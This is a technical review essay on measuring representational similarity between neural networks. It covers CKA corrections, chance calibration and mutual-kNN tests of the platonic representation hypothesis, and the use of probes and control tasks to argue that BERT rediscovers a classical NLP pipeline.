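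Their correction uses three tables of similarities between inputs. $K_A$ and $K_B$ come from the networks' activations, and $K_0$ comes from the inputs themselves. For network A, they find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits $K_A$ and subtract it:

$$K_A' = K_A-\alpha_A K_0.$$

They do the same for network B, then calculate CKA from what remains (after a small adjustment to make the tables valid for CKA).

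One demonstration compared the first layers of two ResNets whose weights had been scrambled with random noise. Their CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The small sample of 20 photographs may also have raised the original scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this separate bias.

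A larger test gave similar results for the early layers. Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, and used pairs of randomized networks to find the range of scores expected without learning. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA was above the random range for all 50 trained pairs. Ordinary CKA was above it for either none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers randomized the weights. From the fifth block onwards, neither version was above the range for more than 4% of the pairs. The deeper layers may really differ, because the two photograph collections have different categories. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that simple subtraction may not work well in those layers.

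The correction can also remove real agreement. If two networks both learn that blue backgrounds often go with ships, some of what they have learned will track how similar the images' pixels are, and the correction will subtract it. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the similarity it removed was spurious.

For text, the result depends on what the researcher subtracts. With Usama and Chang's untrained language models, subtracting similarity in length would test whether length explains their high CKA, but testing the effect of shared words would require a second correction.

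### Do networks use their dominant directions?

Proponents of convergence can reply that dominant directions should count heavily because networks use them. Kornblith and colleagues point out that networks, at least simple linear ones, learn first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also found similar large components in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights. These components largely determine the distances between images, and methods that rely on such distances, including those that transfer a painting's style to a photograph, work well.

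This seems to conflict with the finding that the dominant directions of large classifiers differed between seeds. Network size may explain the discrepancy, since the block structure appeared only in networks that were large relative to their training data. Researchers would therefore have to check each pair of networks for shared dominant directions.

Raghu and colleagues provide some evidence that shared directions are useful. They applied SVCCA to two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and kept only the 25 most important directions in a layer of 512 units. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the whole layer. When they kept individual units instead, chosen at random or by how active they were, they needed many more to reach the same accuracy. But CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, and an output layer with ten units can use at most ten directions of the layer before it, so it is not surprising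 that a few directions were enough. The result also doesn't show that the directions with the most variance are the ones the network needs.

A direct test is to remove the shared dominant directions from both networks, then measure their similarity and performance. In the example with 100 directions, CKA would fall from 0.99 to 0. If performance stayed the same, it didn't depend on the direction that made the networks look similar. A collapse in performance would mean that the shared direction was important and that its large weight in CKA was justified. The researcher should also remove other directions as a control, because removing almost any direction can reduce performance somewhat.

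Similarity alone predicts performance poorly. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared networks trained from different seeds and tested them on CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions. Across the types of corruption, the rank correlation between CKA and the networks' behaviour ranged from about −0.15 to 0.16. In a similar experiment by Cui and colleagues, correcting for the similarity of the inputs raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

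Comparing networks' performance is no substitute for measuring their representations. Umar and Laio trained a linear and a nonlinear network on the same data. The linear network usually made smaller errors, but its representation was less informative about neighbours in the nonlinear network's representation than the other way around.

Penalizing the first component shrank the dominant directions without reducing accuracy, so the classifiers didn't need them to be so large. But the penalty applied throughout training, so the networks could have learned to do without those directions. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the penalty may have had other effects. The experiment comes close to the full test, which would be to remove the directions from finished networks and see whether those networks relied on them.

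In language models, the effect of removing outlier dimensions can depend on the method. Kovaleva and colleagues found in *BERT Busters* (2021) that disabling a tiny number of outlier features made BERT much worse. Timkey and van Schijndel, however, found that the dimensions that dominated distances were often not the ones that mattered most to a model's behaviour. The study of massive activations suggests one way to reconcile these findings. Setting those activations to zero ruined a model's predictions, but replacing them with their average over many texts made almost no difference, so the model needed the large values but not their small variations between texts.

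This also shows a limit of the removal test. A comparison across all tokens includes the contrast between the first token and the others, and removing the direction that encodes this contrast would damage both models. The direction would then pass the test as something the networks use, although it mainly marks where a text begins. Repeating the comparison without the first tokens would show how much of the CKA score came from them.

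## How much of a similarity score is chance or choice of test set?

A similarity score also depends on how many inputs the researcher uses, which ones she chooses, and how many pairs of layers she compares. All three affect the best-known evidence for convergence, Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues checked how much of that result chance could produce, and Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures. Both groups found that some agreement remains but describe it very differently.

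### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave vision models only the pictures and language models only the captions. They then measured mutual kNN with $k=10$, which compares each picture's 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model.

Each layer of a model gives a different representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers should match. The researchers therefore compared every layer of the vision model with every layer of the language model and reported the highest score. The main comparison covers 204 pairs of models, made up of 12 language models and 17 vision models according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* Some of the vision models were trained to classify labelled photographs. Others, such as DINOv2, were trained on pictures alone,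 and CLIP was trained on pictures with captions.

Language models that were better at predicting web text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP shared the most neighbours with the language models, as one would expect from its training, and shared fewer after further training to classify photographs. Language models that shared more neighbours with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

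The scores are low. Koepke and colleagues report a mutual kNN of 0.135 for one typical pair, the base version of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA 3B. This means that, on average, the two models share between one and two of an input's 10 nearest neighbours.

### What chance alone would give

If the two models are unrelated, each of the language model's 10 nearest neighbours has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being one of the vision model's 10. The expected mutual kNN is therefore $k/(n-1)$, or 0.0098, regardless of how wide the layers are. The observed 0.135 is about 14 times as high.

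Chance has a much larger effect on CKA. Suppose that two layers have $d$ units each, and that all their activations for $n$ inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The top of the CKA fraction, $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, contains one squared entry for each of the $d^2$ pairs of units. Each entry is a sum of $n$ random products. It averages zero, but its square averages $n$, so the squares add up to about $nd^2$ and never cancel. The bottom of the fraction compares each layer with itself. Its pairs of different units also contribute about $nd^2$, and the $d$ units paired with themselves contribute about $n^2$ each. The result is

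$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{n^2d+nd^2}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Width also raises the score when the networks really do share something, as Gröger and colleagues prove. Suppose that each unit has a correlation of 0.5 with one counterpart in the other network and none with the other units. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With $n$ inputs it is about $(0.25n+d)/(n+d)$. For 1,024 inputs, the two formulas give:

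| Units per layer | CKA of unrelated layers | CKA when the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The layers in the 204 pairs range in width from about 190 to about 8,200 units. More capable language models tend to be wider, so CKA could rise with capability even if the true similarity stayed the same.

Real activations are less inflated than random numbers because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, the effective number of dimensions is

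$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

and $d_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $d$ in the formula for chance. If all directions have equal variance, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of units. If one direction holds half the variance, it is less than 4, no matter how wide the layer is.

A layer's effective dimension can be much smaller than its number of units, which greatly lowers the CKA expected by chance. In a test on ImageNet photographs, Koepke and colleagues found that the first three components held 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other, so the effective dimensions are at most 41 and 31. The two layers have 768 and 3,200 units. With 1,024 inputs, the formula for random numbers predicts a chance CKA of 0.57 from the unit counts, but no more than about 0.03 from the effective dimensions.

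Width still matters in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within two families, using the same 1,024 pictures each time. The score that chance could produce rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). Other layers may also spread their variance more evenly than those in the ImageNet test, and a search for the highest CKA may tend to select them.

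RSA largely avoids the problem because its score is a correlation. For unrelated representations, the score falls below zero by chance as often as above it, and its average stays near zero at any width.

### Shuffling the captions

Researchers don't have to rely on these formulas, because they can measure chance directly. Gröger and colleagues first calculate the ordinary score. They then shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a caption from some other picture, and calculate the score again. They repeat the shuffle 500 times, pool the 500 shuffled scores with the real one, and sort all 501. The 476th, about 95% of the way up, becomes the threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

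$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1. In the table above, shuffling would give thresholds close to the middle column, so the calibrated score would be about 0.25 at every width. For example, $(0.85-0.80)/(1-0.80)=0.25$.

Searching for the best pair of layers needs its own correction. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 scores will usually be above average even if the models are unrelated. The researchers therefore apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recalculate all 768 scores and keep the highest. Repeating this 500 times shows how high the best score gets by chance. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best is not enough. In a simulation with pure noise, scores corrected this way still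 rose with the number of layers.

After this correction, all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would explain, by both CKA and mutual kNN. But the correlation between a language model's capability ranking and its linear CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With mutual kNN, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

Mutual kNN hardly changed because little of its score came from chance agreement. If the 1,024 items are roughly independent, shuffled scores vary around 0.010 with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Even the best of 768 pairs of layers would reach only about 0.013 by chance, which is small compared with 0.135.

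Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in CKA disappears after calibration. The correlation is still 0.45, but the 204 pairs include only 12 language models. With 12 independent observations, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The data are therefore compatible with either no trend or a moderate one. For a version of CKA that already removes the bias from width, calibration lowered the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01, which suggests that the search over layers produced part of the original trend.

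Calibration weakens the evidence that CKA rises with capability, but CKA between vision and language models can remain high after calibration. Koepke and colleagues applied the same kind of calibration to the same 1,024 pictures, with new captions by Google's Gemini model, and obtained CKA scores between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on caption length. They used a nonlinear version of CKA, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but chance can't explain calibrated scores that high.

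### A larger test set

A score can be far above chance and still depend on the size of the test set. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours among a million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from the web collection LAION. Mutual kNN between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with the original set to 0.008 with 15 million items. With only the nearest neighbour ($k=1$), it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

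In the small set, an item's nearest neighbour was often not very similar to it. When the collection grew to a million, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for captions and from 0.80 to 0.91 for pictures. With these closer candidates available, the vision and language models had different nearest neighbours. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same make.

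Agreement was stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection. With $k=n/100$, the neighbourhood is the nearest 1% of items, which is about 10 in the original set and 10,000 in a set of a million. A hypothetical example shows how agreement can fall when $k$ is fixed but stay stable when $k$ grows. Suppose two models cluster pictures into the same 100 categories but arrange the pictures within each category in unrelated ways. If the test set has 11 pictures per category, each picture's 10 nearest neighbours are the other 10 pictures in its category in both models, so mutual kNN with $k=10$ is 1. If there are 10,001 pictures per category, the 10 nearest neighbours come from 10,000 candidates, and the expected score is 0.001. With $k=10{,}000$, the score is 1 again.

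Koepke and colleagues tested whether mutual kNN falls in any large collection, even for very similar models, by comparing models of the same kind in collections of up to a million items. With $k=1$, two sizes of OpenLLaMA always scored between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP agreed less with each other, but their scores were also much more stable than those between vision and language models. Scores for models of the same kind fell by at most half, while those between vision and language models fell roughly fiftyfold.

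The comparison between DINOv2 and CLIP is the fairest of these, because the two OpenLLaMA models share developers and a design, and Meta trained the smaller DINOv2 models to imitate the largest one. Even DINOv2 and CLIP have an advantage over an image model paired with a language model, because they receive identical pictures, whereas a caption leaves out much of what its picture shows. The control rules out a general failure of mutual kNN, but some of the gap may come from what the captions omit.

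A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, a much larger multiple than in the original experiment, and proponents could cite this as evidence of convergence. Koepke and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison. Two identical representations would agree at every neighbourhood size, so they argue that a model pair sharing less than 1% of its nearest neighbours has not converged, however unlikely that overlap would be by chance. This is a good argument against the claim that the models have reached a common representation. Testing whether they are slowly approaching one requires checking whether agreement still rises with capability in the larger set. With a million items, it didn't for $k=10$, but it did for $k=n/100$.

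### What counts as local?

Gröger and colleagues call mutual kNN a local measure because it considers only each item's nearest neighbours, and CKA a global one because it uses all pairs of items. They conclude that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" and name this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues object that 10 neighbours out of 1,024 are not local in any useful sense, because in a sparse test set the nearest 1% may share only a broad category. In their view, the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that doesn't are "different views of the same coarse overlap".

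The measurements are consistent. Gröger and colleagues showed that agreement about the nearest 1% exceeds chance and rises with capability, and Koepke and colleagues found the same in a set of a million. But the Aristotelian hypothesis doesn't specify the size of a neighbourhood, and its evidence comes from neighbourhoods of about 1% of the set or more. In the set of 1,024, the rise with capability was clearest with $k=10$, while with $k=100$ it flattened for the larger models. In the set of a million, the rise vanished with $k=10$. Agreement therefore seems to rise most clearly with capability at an intermediate scale, coarser than "the same car" but finer than "the same tenth of Wikipedia".

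Calibration weakened only the trend in CKA. If both measures captured the same coarse overlap, it should have affected both trends in the same way. One possible explanation is that CKA depends mostly on a few dominant directions, which even the weaker language models may already share with vision models.

Gröger and colleagues also claim that models match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those items are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2\sigma^2)$, so that with a small $\sigma$ only very close items count. With $\sigma=0.1$, raw scores were near 1 but calibrated scores were near 0.

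This test may have been too strict to detect any agreement. DINOv2's average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour in the small set was 0.80, which corresponds to a distance of 0.63 if the researchers scaled each representation to length 1, as in the original protocol. With $\sigma=0.1$, a neighbour at that distance has a weight of about two billionths, so the score depends almost entirely on each item's similarity to itself, which is the same in every model. Raw scores would be near 1 and calibrated scores near 0 whether or not the models agreed about distances. With $\sigma=0.5$, the same neighbour has a weight of 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues did find agreement above chance.

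### One caption, many pictures

The original experiment paired each picture with one caption, but a caption like "a red bus by the sea" fits many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of this pairing on a dataset with 12 generated pictures per caption. Mutual kNN fell from 0.119 with one picture per caption to 0.012 with all 12. Adding captions to each picture had a similar effect. On the same data, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as they added pictures, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59.

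Mutual kNN falls because twelve pictures of a red bus by the sea are each other's nearest neighbours, whereas the nearest neighbours of their caption have to be other captions. The models haven't changed, and their overall arrangements match as closely as before. Koepke and colleagues accept that the fall is a limitation of the measure and not evidence that the models disagree.

The same limitation could explain part of the fall from 0.135 to 0.008. On Wikipedia, one caption could often describe many pictures. The researchers found 2,361 copies of the caption "Town hall" and removed repeated captions, but this still leaves many town halls whose captions differ only in the name of the town. To test whether vague captions caused the fall, they had Gemini write descriptions of about 500 words for a million pictures. Scores were higher than with the original captions, but they still fell as the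 collection grew.

In a separate analysis of ImageNet photographs, Koepke and colleagues compared models without counting neighbours. They reduced each model's representations to the first few principal components and compared the results with RSA. Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all components. Including the remaining components lowered agreement between two vision models or two language models by at most 0.02. Those components contributed to the order of distances within each model, so they were not simply noise. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. Eleven other language models gave much the same pattern.

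CKA would have missed this. Those three components made up 80% of its weight, and adding the others lowered it by only 0.01.

Some of the ImageNet results fit this conclusion less well. Agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level for two vision models when the comparison used only distances between photographs of the same category, but only 51% to 58% when it used all photographs together. If the models shared only broad categories, the figure within categories should have been lower. Vision and language models seem to share some finer structure as well, though less than models of the same kind do.

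The number of components that matter also depends on the measure. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the Wikipedia comparison with mutual kNN and found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement. The agreement collapsed when they kept far fewer. Three components may be enough to arrange photographs into broad groups, but finding an item's 10 nearest neighbors among 1,024 takes more detail.

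### Different pictures and captions

Researchers can change a similarity score considerably without changing the models or the number of items. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pictures but used longer Gemini captions, which raised calibrated RSA between vision and language models from 0.48 to 0.64. The score levelled off once captions reached about 250 words.

The score also depends on the mix of pictures in the test set. Mutual kNN between pairs of vision models ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 with one ImageNet photograph from each category, and from 0.73 to 0.82 with 20 from each. With 20, a picture's 10 nearest neighbours can all come from its own category, and in any good vision model they will. With one, the neighbours have to come from other categories, so the score depends on comparisons such as whether a spaniel is closer to a wolf or to a cat, and models differ more on these.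 A test set with many examples of a few familiar things could therefore produce a high score.

Even the ranking of model pairs by similarity can change with the test set. Ciernik and colleagues found in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that the ranking carries over to other images better for vision models that learn without labels than for others. They also found that the link between similarity and task performance varied with the dataset and was strongest for datasets that cover a single domain.

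This weakens any general conclusion drawn from one set of Wikipedia pictures, especially about CLIP and the classifiers among the 17 vision models. The results for DINOv2, which learned without labels, are more likely to hold for other pictures. But the study compared vision models with each other, so its findings may not apply when one of the models reads captions.

### Do newer models follow the trend?

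Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would become more like vision models as they improved, so models released since then provide a further test. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line relating performance on a benchmark to mutual kNN with DINOv2 for 19 of the older language models. They checked how well the line predicted the scores of 36 newer models using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the newer models' average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

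The old trend partly continued on HellaSwag, a test of common sense ($R^2$ = 0.30), and on predicting Wikipedia text ($R^2$ = 0.49). On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. The newer models scored higher on these tests without becoming more similar to DINOv2. Post-training, including chat training, doesn't seem to be responsible, because newer models without it also departed from the trend.

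These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The lowest value, −1.75, was for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. Performance on GSM8K explained only about a third of the variation among the older models, so the line was already a poor basis for predictions. The newer language models were also compared with the same vision models, DINOv2, as the older ones. If DINOv2 represents only part of what a caption describes, improving the language model can't keep increasing the similarity between them. The result was the same for all four sizes of DINOv2, but the researchers didn't test newer vision models alongside newer language models.

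The choice of test set also affects this result. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models, old and new, with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They measured the correlation between mutual kNN and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pictures. On DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66 both before and after calibration. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason for the difference. Herbst and colleagues suggest that a strong correlation requires clean captions that describe what is visible. Scores on GSM8K showed no significant correlation with similarity, perhaps because solving arithmetic problems has little to do with what pictures show.

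The two groups asked slightly different questions. A correlation across 21 models can be high because the old, weak models have low scores, even if the best models have stopped improving. Koepke and colleagues tested more directly whether the trend continues, by checking whether the line for older models predicts the newer models' scores. But they used only the short original captions for this test. Herbst and colleagues used better captions but kept 1,024 items and $k=10$, so their results also concern agreement about the nearest 1% of items. A stronger test would use newer vision and language models, careful descriptions and a collection large enough to contain close matches.

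## When probes find the same stages in two networks, what did the probe supply?

The claim that networks rediscover the stages of hand-built language software depends on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The researcher chooses the properties and supplies the labelled examples, and the probe itself learns from those examples. If the same kind of probe succeeds on two networks, some of that success may come from the probe and its labels.

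### How researchers located BERT's stages

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied the larger, 24-layer version of BERT. They chose eight tasks from traditional language processing. The simplest was labelling parts of speech, and others included finding phrases, working out which word depends on which, identifying semantic roles (who did what to whom) and resolving coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They used two methods to estimate where in BERT the information for each task lay.

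One method gives the probe a weighted average of all the layers. If $h_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, the probe receives $\gamma\sum_\ell s_\ell h_\ell$, where $\gamma$ sets the scale and the weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights together with the probe, so the layers that help most should end up with the largest weights. The weighted average of the layer numbers, $\sum_\ell \ell s_\ell$, is called the task's centre of gravity.

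The other method trains a series of probes. The most restricted probe sees only the word vectors that enter BERT, known as layer 0, the next also sees layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the task's expected layer is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}\Delta_\ell}.$$

The expected layers roughly followed the traditional order: about 3.4 for parts of speech, 3.8 for phrases, 5.7 for dependencies, 6.5 for semantic roles and 9.5 for coreference. Tenney and colleagues didn't claim that BERT follows this order strictly. They also described sentences in which an early assignment, such as a word's part of speech, changed once later layers had more information about the meaning.

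### Does the order hold up?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested this conclusion statistically and found that the two methods disagree. The expected layers correlate with the traditional order of the eight tasks at 0.93, but the centres of gravity correlate with it at only 0.32, which could easily be chance. All the centres of gravity lie between 11.7 and 15.8, not far from the 12 that equal weights would give.

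The expected layer is also easy to misread. For every task, the largest single improvement came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came at layer 1. Suppose that task A gains 9 points at layer 1 and another point spread evenly over layers 2 to 24, while task B gains 5 points at layer 1 and 5 points spread evenly over the rest. The expected layer is 2.2 for A and 7 for B. Task B seems to happen almost five layers later, even though both tasks improve most at layer 1.

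Niu and colleagues call the evidence for the pipeline "at best, inconclusive". They argue that it fits equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. Part of the original finding still holds, because tasks that involve meaning do benefit more from the upper layers than part-of-speech labelling does, but this is a much weaker finding than a sequence of separate stages.

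An earlier study by Jawahar and colleagues also reported surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. It tested ten tasks on a 12-layer BERT, and Niu and colleagues reanalysed the results. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones had their best layer between layers 6 and 9. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and whether it was syntactic or semantic was only 0.27. Differences in accuracy between layers could also be tiny, such as 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11 for identifying a sentence's tense.

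Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns which layers and words to draw on for each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds, and the rank correlation for syntactic and semantic tasks fell to 0.13. The probe relied most on different layers for different sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. The words it relied on were much more consistent and usually made linguistic sense. For instance, it relied on the verb to identify the tense. Niu and colleagues therefore accept that BERT represents linguistic structure, but doubt that this structure is organized by layer.

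These results also depend on how researchers classify the tasks. Three of the five semantic tasks concern tense and whether the subject or object is singular or plural, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical. Moving all three to the syntactic group raises the rank correlation in Jawahar and colleagues' results from 0.27 to 0.60. The two remaining semantic tasks are too few to support the pipeline claim, but the change shows that how researchers classify tasks, before they look at the network, can determine whether stages appear.

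Two networks are also more likely to agree by chance when there are fewer stages. Three broad stages can come in only six orders, so two networks with unrelated orders would agree one time in six.

### Do newer models have the same stages?

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order of stages in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, although the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model. When it examined parts of speech more closely, the pattern was less regular than the overall order suggested.

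*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) extended the search to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, and to six languages. Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as tense or number. Linear probes identified the lemma with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy fell in later layers, to about 30% in one model. They identified the inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at almost every layer of almost every model. Li and Subramani conclude that transformers organise linguistic information in similar ways despite large differences in size and training.

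The similarity is real, but it is weak evidence for the pipeline. A property that a probe can decode equally well at every layer doesn't mark a stage. The decline for lemmas may simply reflect how transformers mix in context from layer to layer, which should make the original word harder to decode.

The claim that syntax comes before semantics has better support. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls this order the "emergent consensus" about large language models and partially confirms it with geometric methods that complement the usual probes. Agreement between different kinds of method is stronger evidence than another success with the same kind of probe, but a partial separation of syntax and semantics does not establish the whole of the old pipeline.

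### What a probe can learn by itself

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. "The" is a determiner and "of" is a preposition. A probe that can recognise individual words from a network's activations can therefore memorise most of the part-of-speech labels, even if the network has learned no grammar. Suppose networks A and B have nothing in common except that both preserve which word they received. A researcher trains one probe on A and another on B, using the same labelled sentences. Both probes learn the same table of words and labels from these sentences, and she reports that both networks represent parts of speech.

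To measure how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word an arbitrary label. For parts of speech, they drew the label at random from the 45 real tags and used it for every occurrence of the word, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. No network could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

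Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 percentage points, but it let the probe memorise nearly all the arbitrary ones. With a second hidden layer, accuracy on the arbitrary tags was 93.2% and selectivity was 4.2. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged. Probes are also commonly restricted with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their inputs and units during training, but this didn't reliably help.

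Hewitt and Liang did the same for syntactic dependencies, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. In the control task, each word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These three rules were probably easier to memorise than 45 tags, so selectivity scores for different tasks aren't directly comparable.

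Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the labels. A word like "run" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe that gets both uses right must draw on context. But high accuracy doesn't show that the network learned to use context helpfully. Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's trained word vectors through recurrent layers with random weights. A linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained recurrent layers.

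### Does the same probe make layers comparable?

There is still a good defence of comparing layers. Researchers use the same kind of probe at every layer, so the probe's capacity can't by itself explain why probes do better at some layers than others. If two networks show the same pattern across their layers, the pattern must come from the networks.

The defence fails if memorising is easier at some layers than at others, and Hewitt and Liang's results show that it is. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the same linear probe's accuracy on the arbitrary tags:

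| Representation | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. The probe is slightly less accurate on the real tags with layer 2 than with layer 1, so layer 2 is more selective only because the probe memorises less from it. A researcher would conclude that layer 1 represents parts of speech better if they ranked the layers by accuracy, but would choose layer 2 if they ranked them by selectivity.

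This could also explain why parts of speech appear early. If word identity fades with depth, as it did in Li and Subramani's models, a task that mostly requires recognising words will look like an early stage. The same would happen in any two networks that start from words and gradually add context, whether or not they learned similar grammar.

Selectivity doesn't always help to test this. It was close to zero for Li and Subramani's lemma task, but that is expected. A word usually has only one dictionary form, so the real task, like the control, is mostly memorising a label for each word.

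In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) reduced the influence of word identity by subtracting each word's input vector from its representation at later layers, then trained probes to recover the dependencies in a sentence. The probes typically worked best in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half of the network. Fading word identity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern for syntax.

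### Information or ease of access?

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection. A network computes its representation $R$ from the sentence $S$ alone, so $R$ can't contain more information about the labels $T$ than the sentence does:

$$I(T;R)\le I(T;S).$$

If every sentence has a different representation, each layer contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence. The same is true of a network with random weights. On this view, it doesn't matter if the probe learns the task. A more powerful probe gives a better estimate of the information present, so researchers should use the most accurate one they can find.

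If Pimentel and colleagues are right, almost any two networks both contain information about syntax, so finding it in both can't be evidence of convergence. Their practical disagreement with Hewitt and Liang may be smaller than it looks. Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the full representation with a version that has the linguistic structure removed, such as one that keeps only the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead remove that structure from the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argued in *An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes* that the two methods are equivalent for choosing a probe. The errors of the two criteria differ only in terms that don't affect the choice, and in experiments the criteria largely agreed. Both in effect measure how much a probe gains beyond what word identity provides.

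The equivalence concerns the choice of a probe. Selectivity is still an unfair way to compare two networks, because a network can score higher merely by making words harder to recognise.

A claim about convergence has to be about how easily a probe can extract a property. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring this by description length. If two people both have a network's activations but only one has the labels, the description length is the fewest bits that person needs to send the labels to the other. The thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes this measure as quantifying the probe's accuracy and complexity together.

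In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. With $K$ possible labels, the first $t_1$ cost $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both people then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block, so confident correct predictions make the message shorter. They retrain the probe after each block. If the blocks end at labels $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_m$, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}),$$

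where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels gives to the correct labels in the next block.

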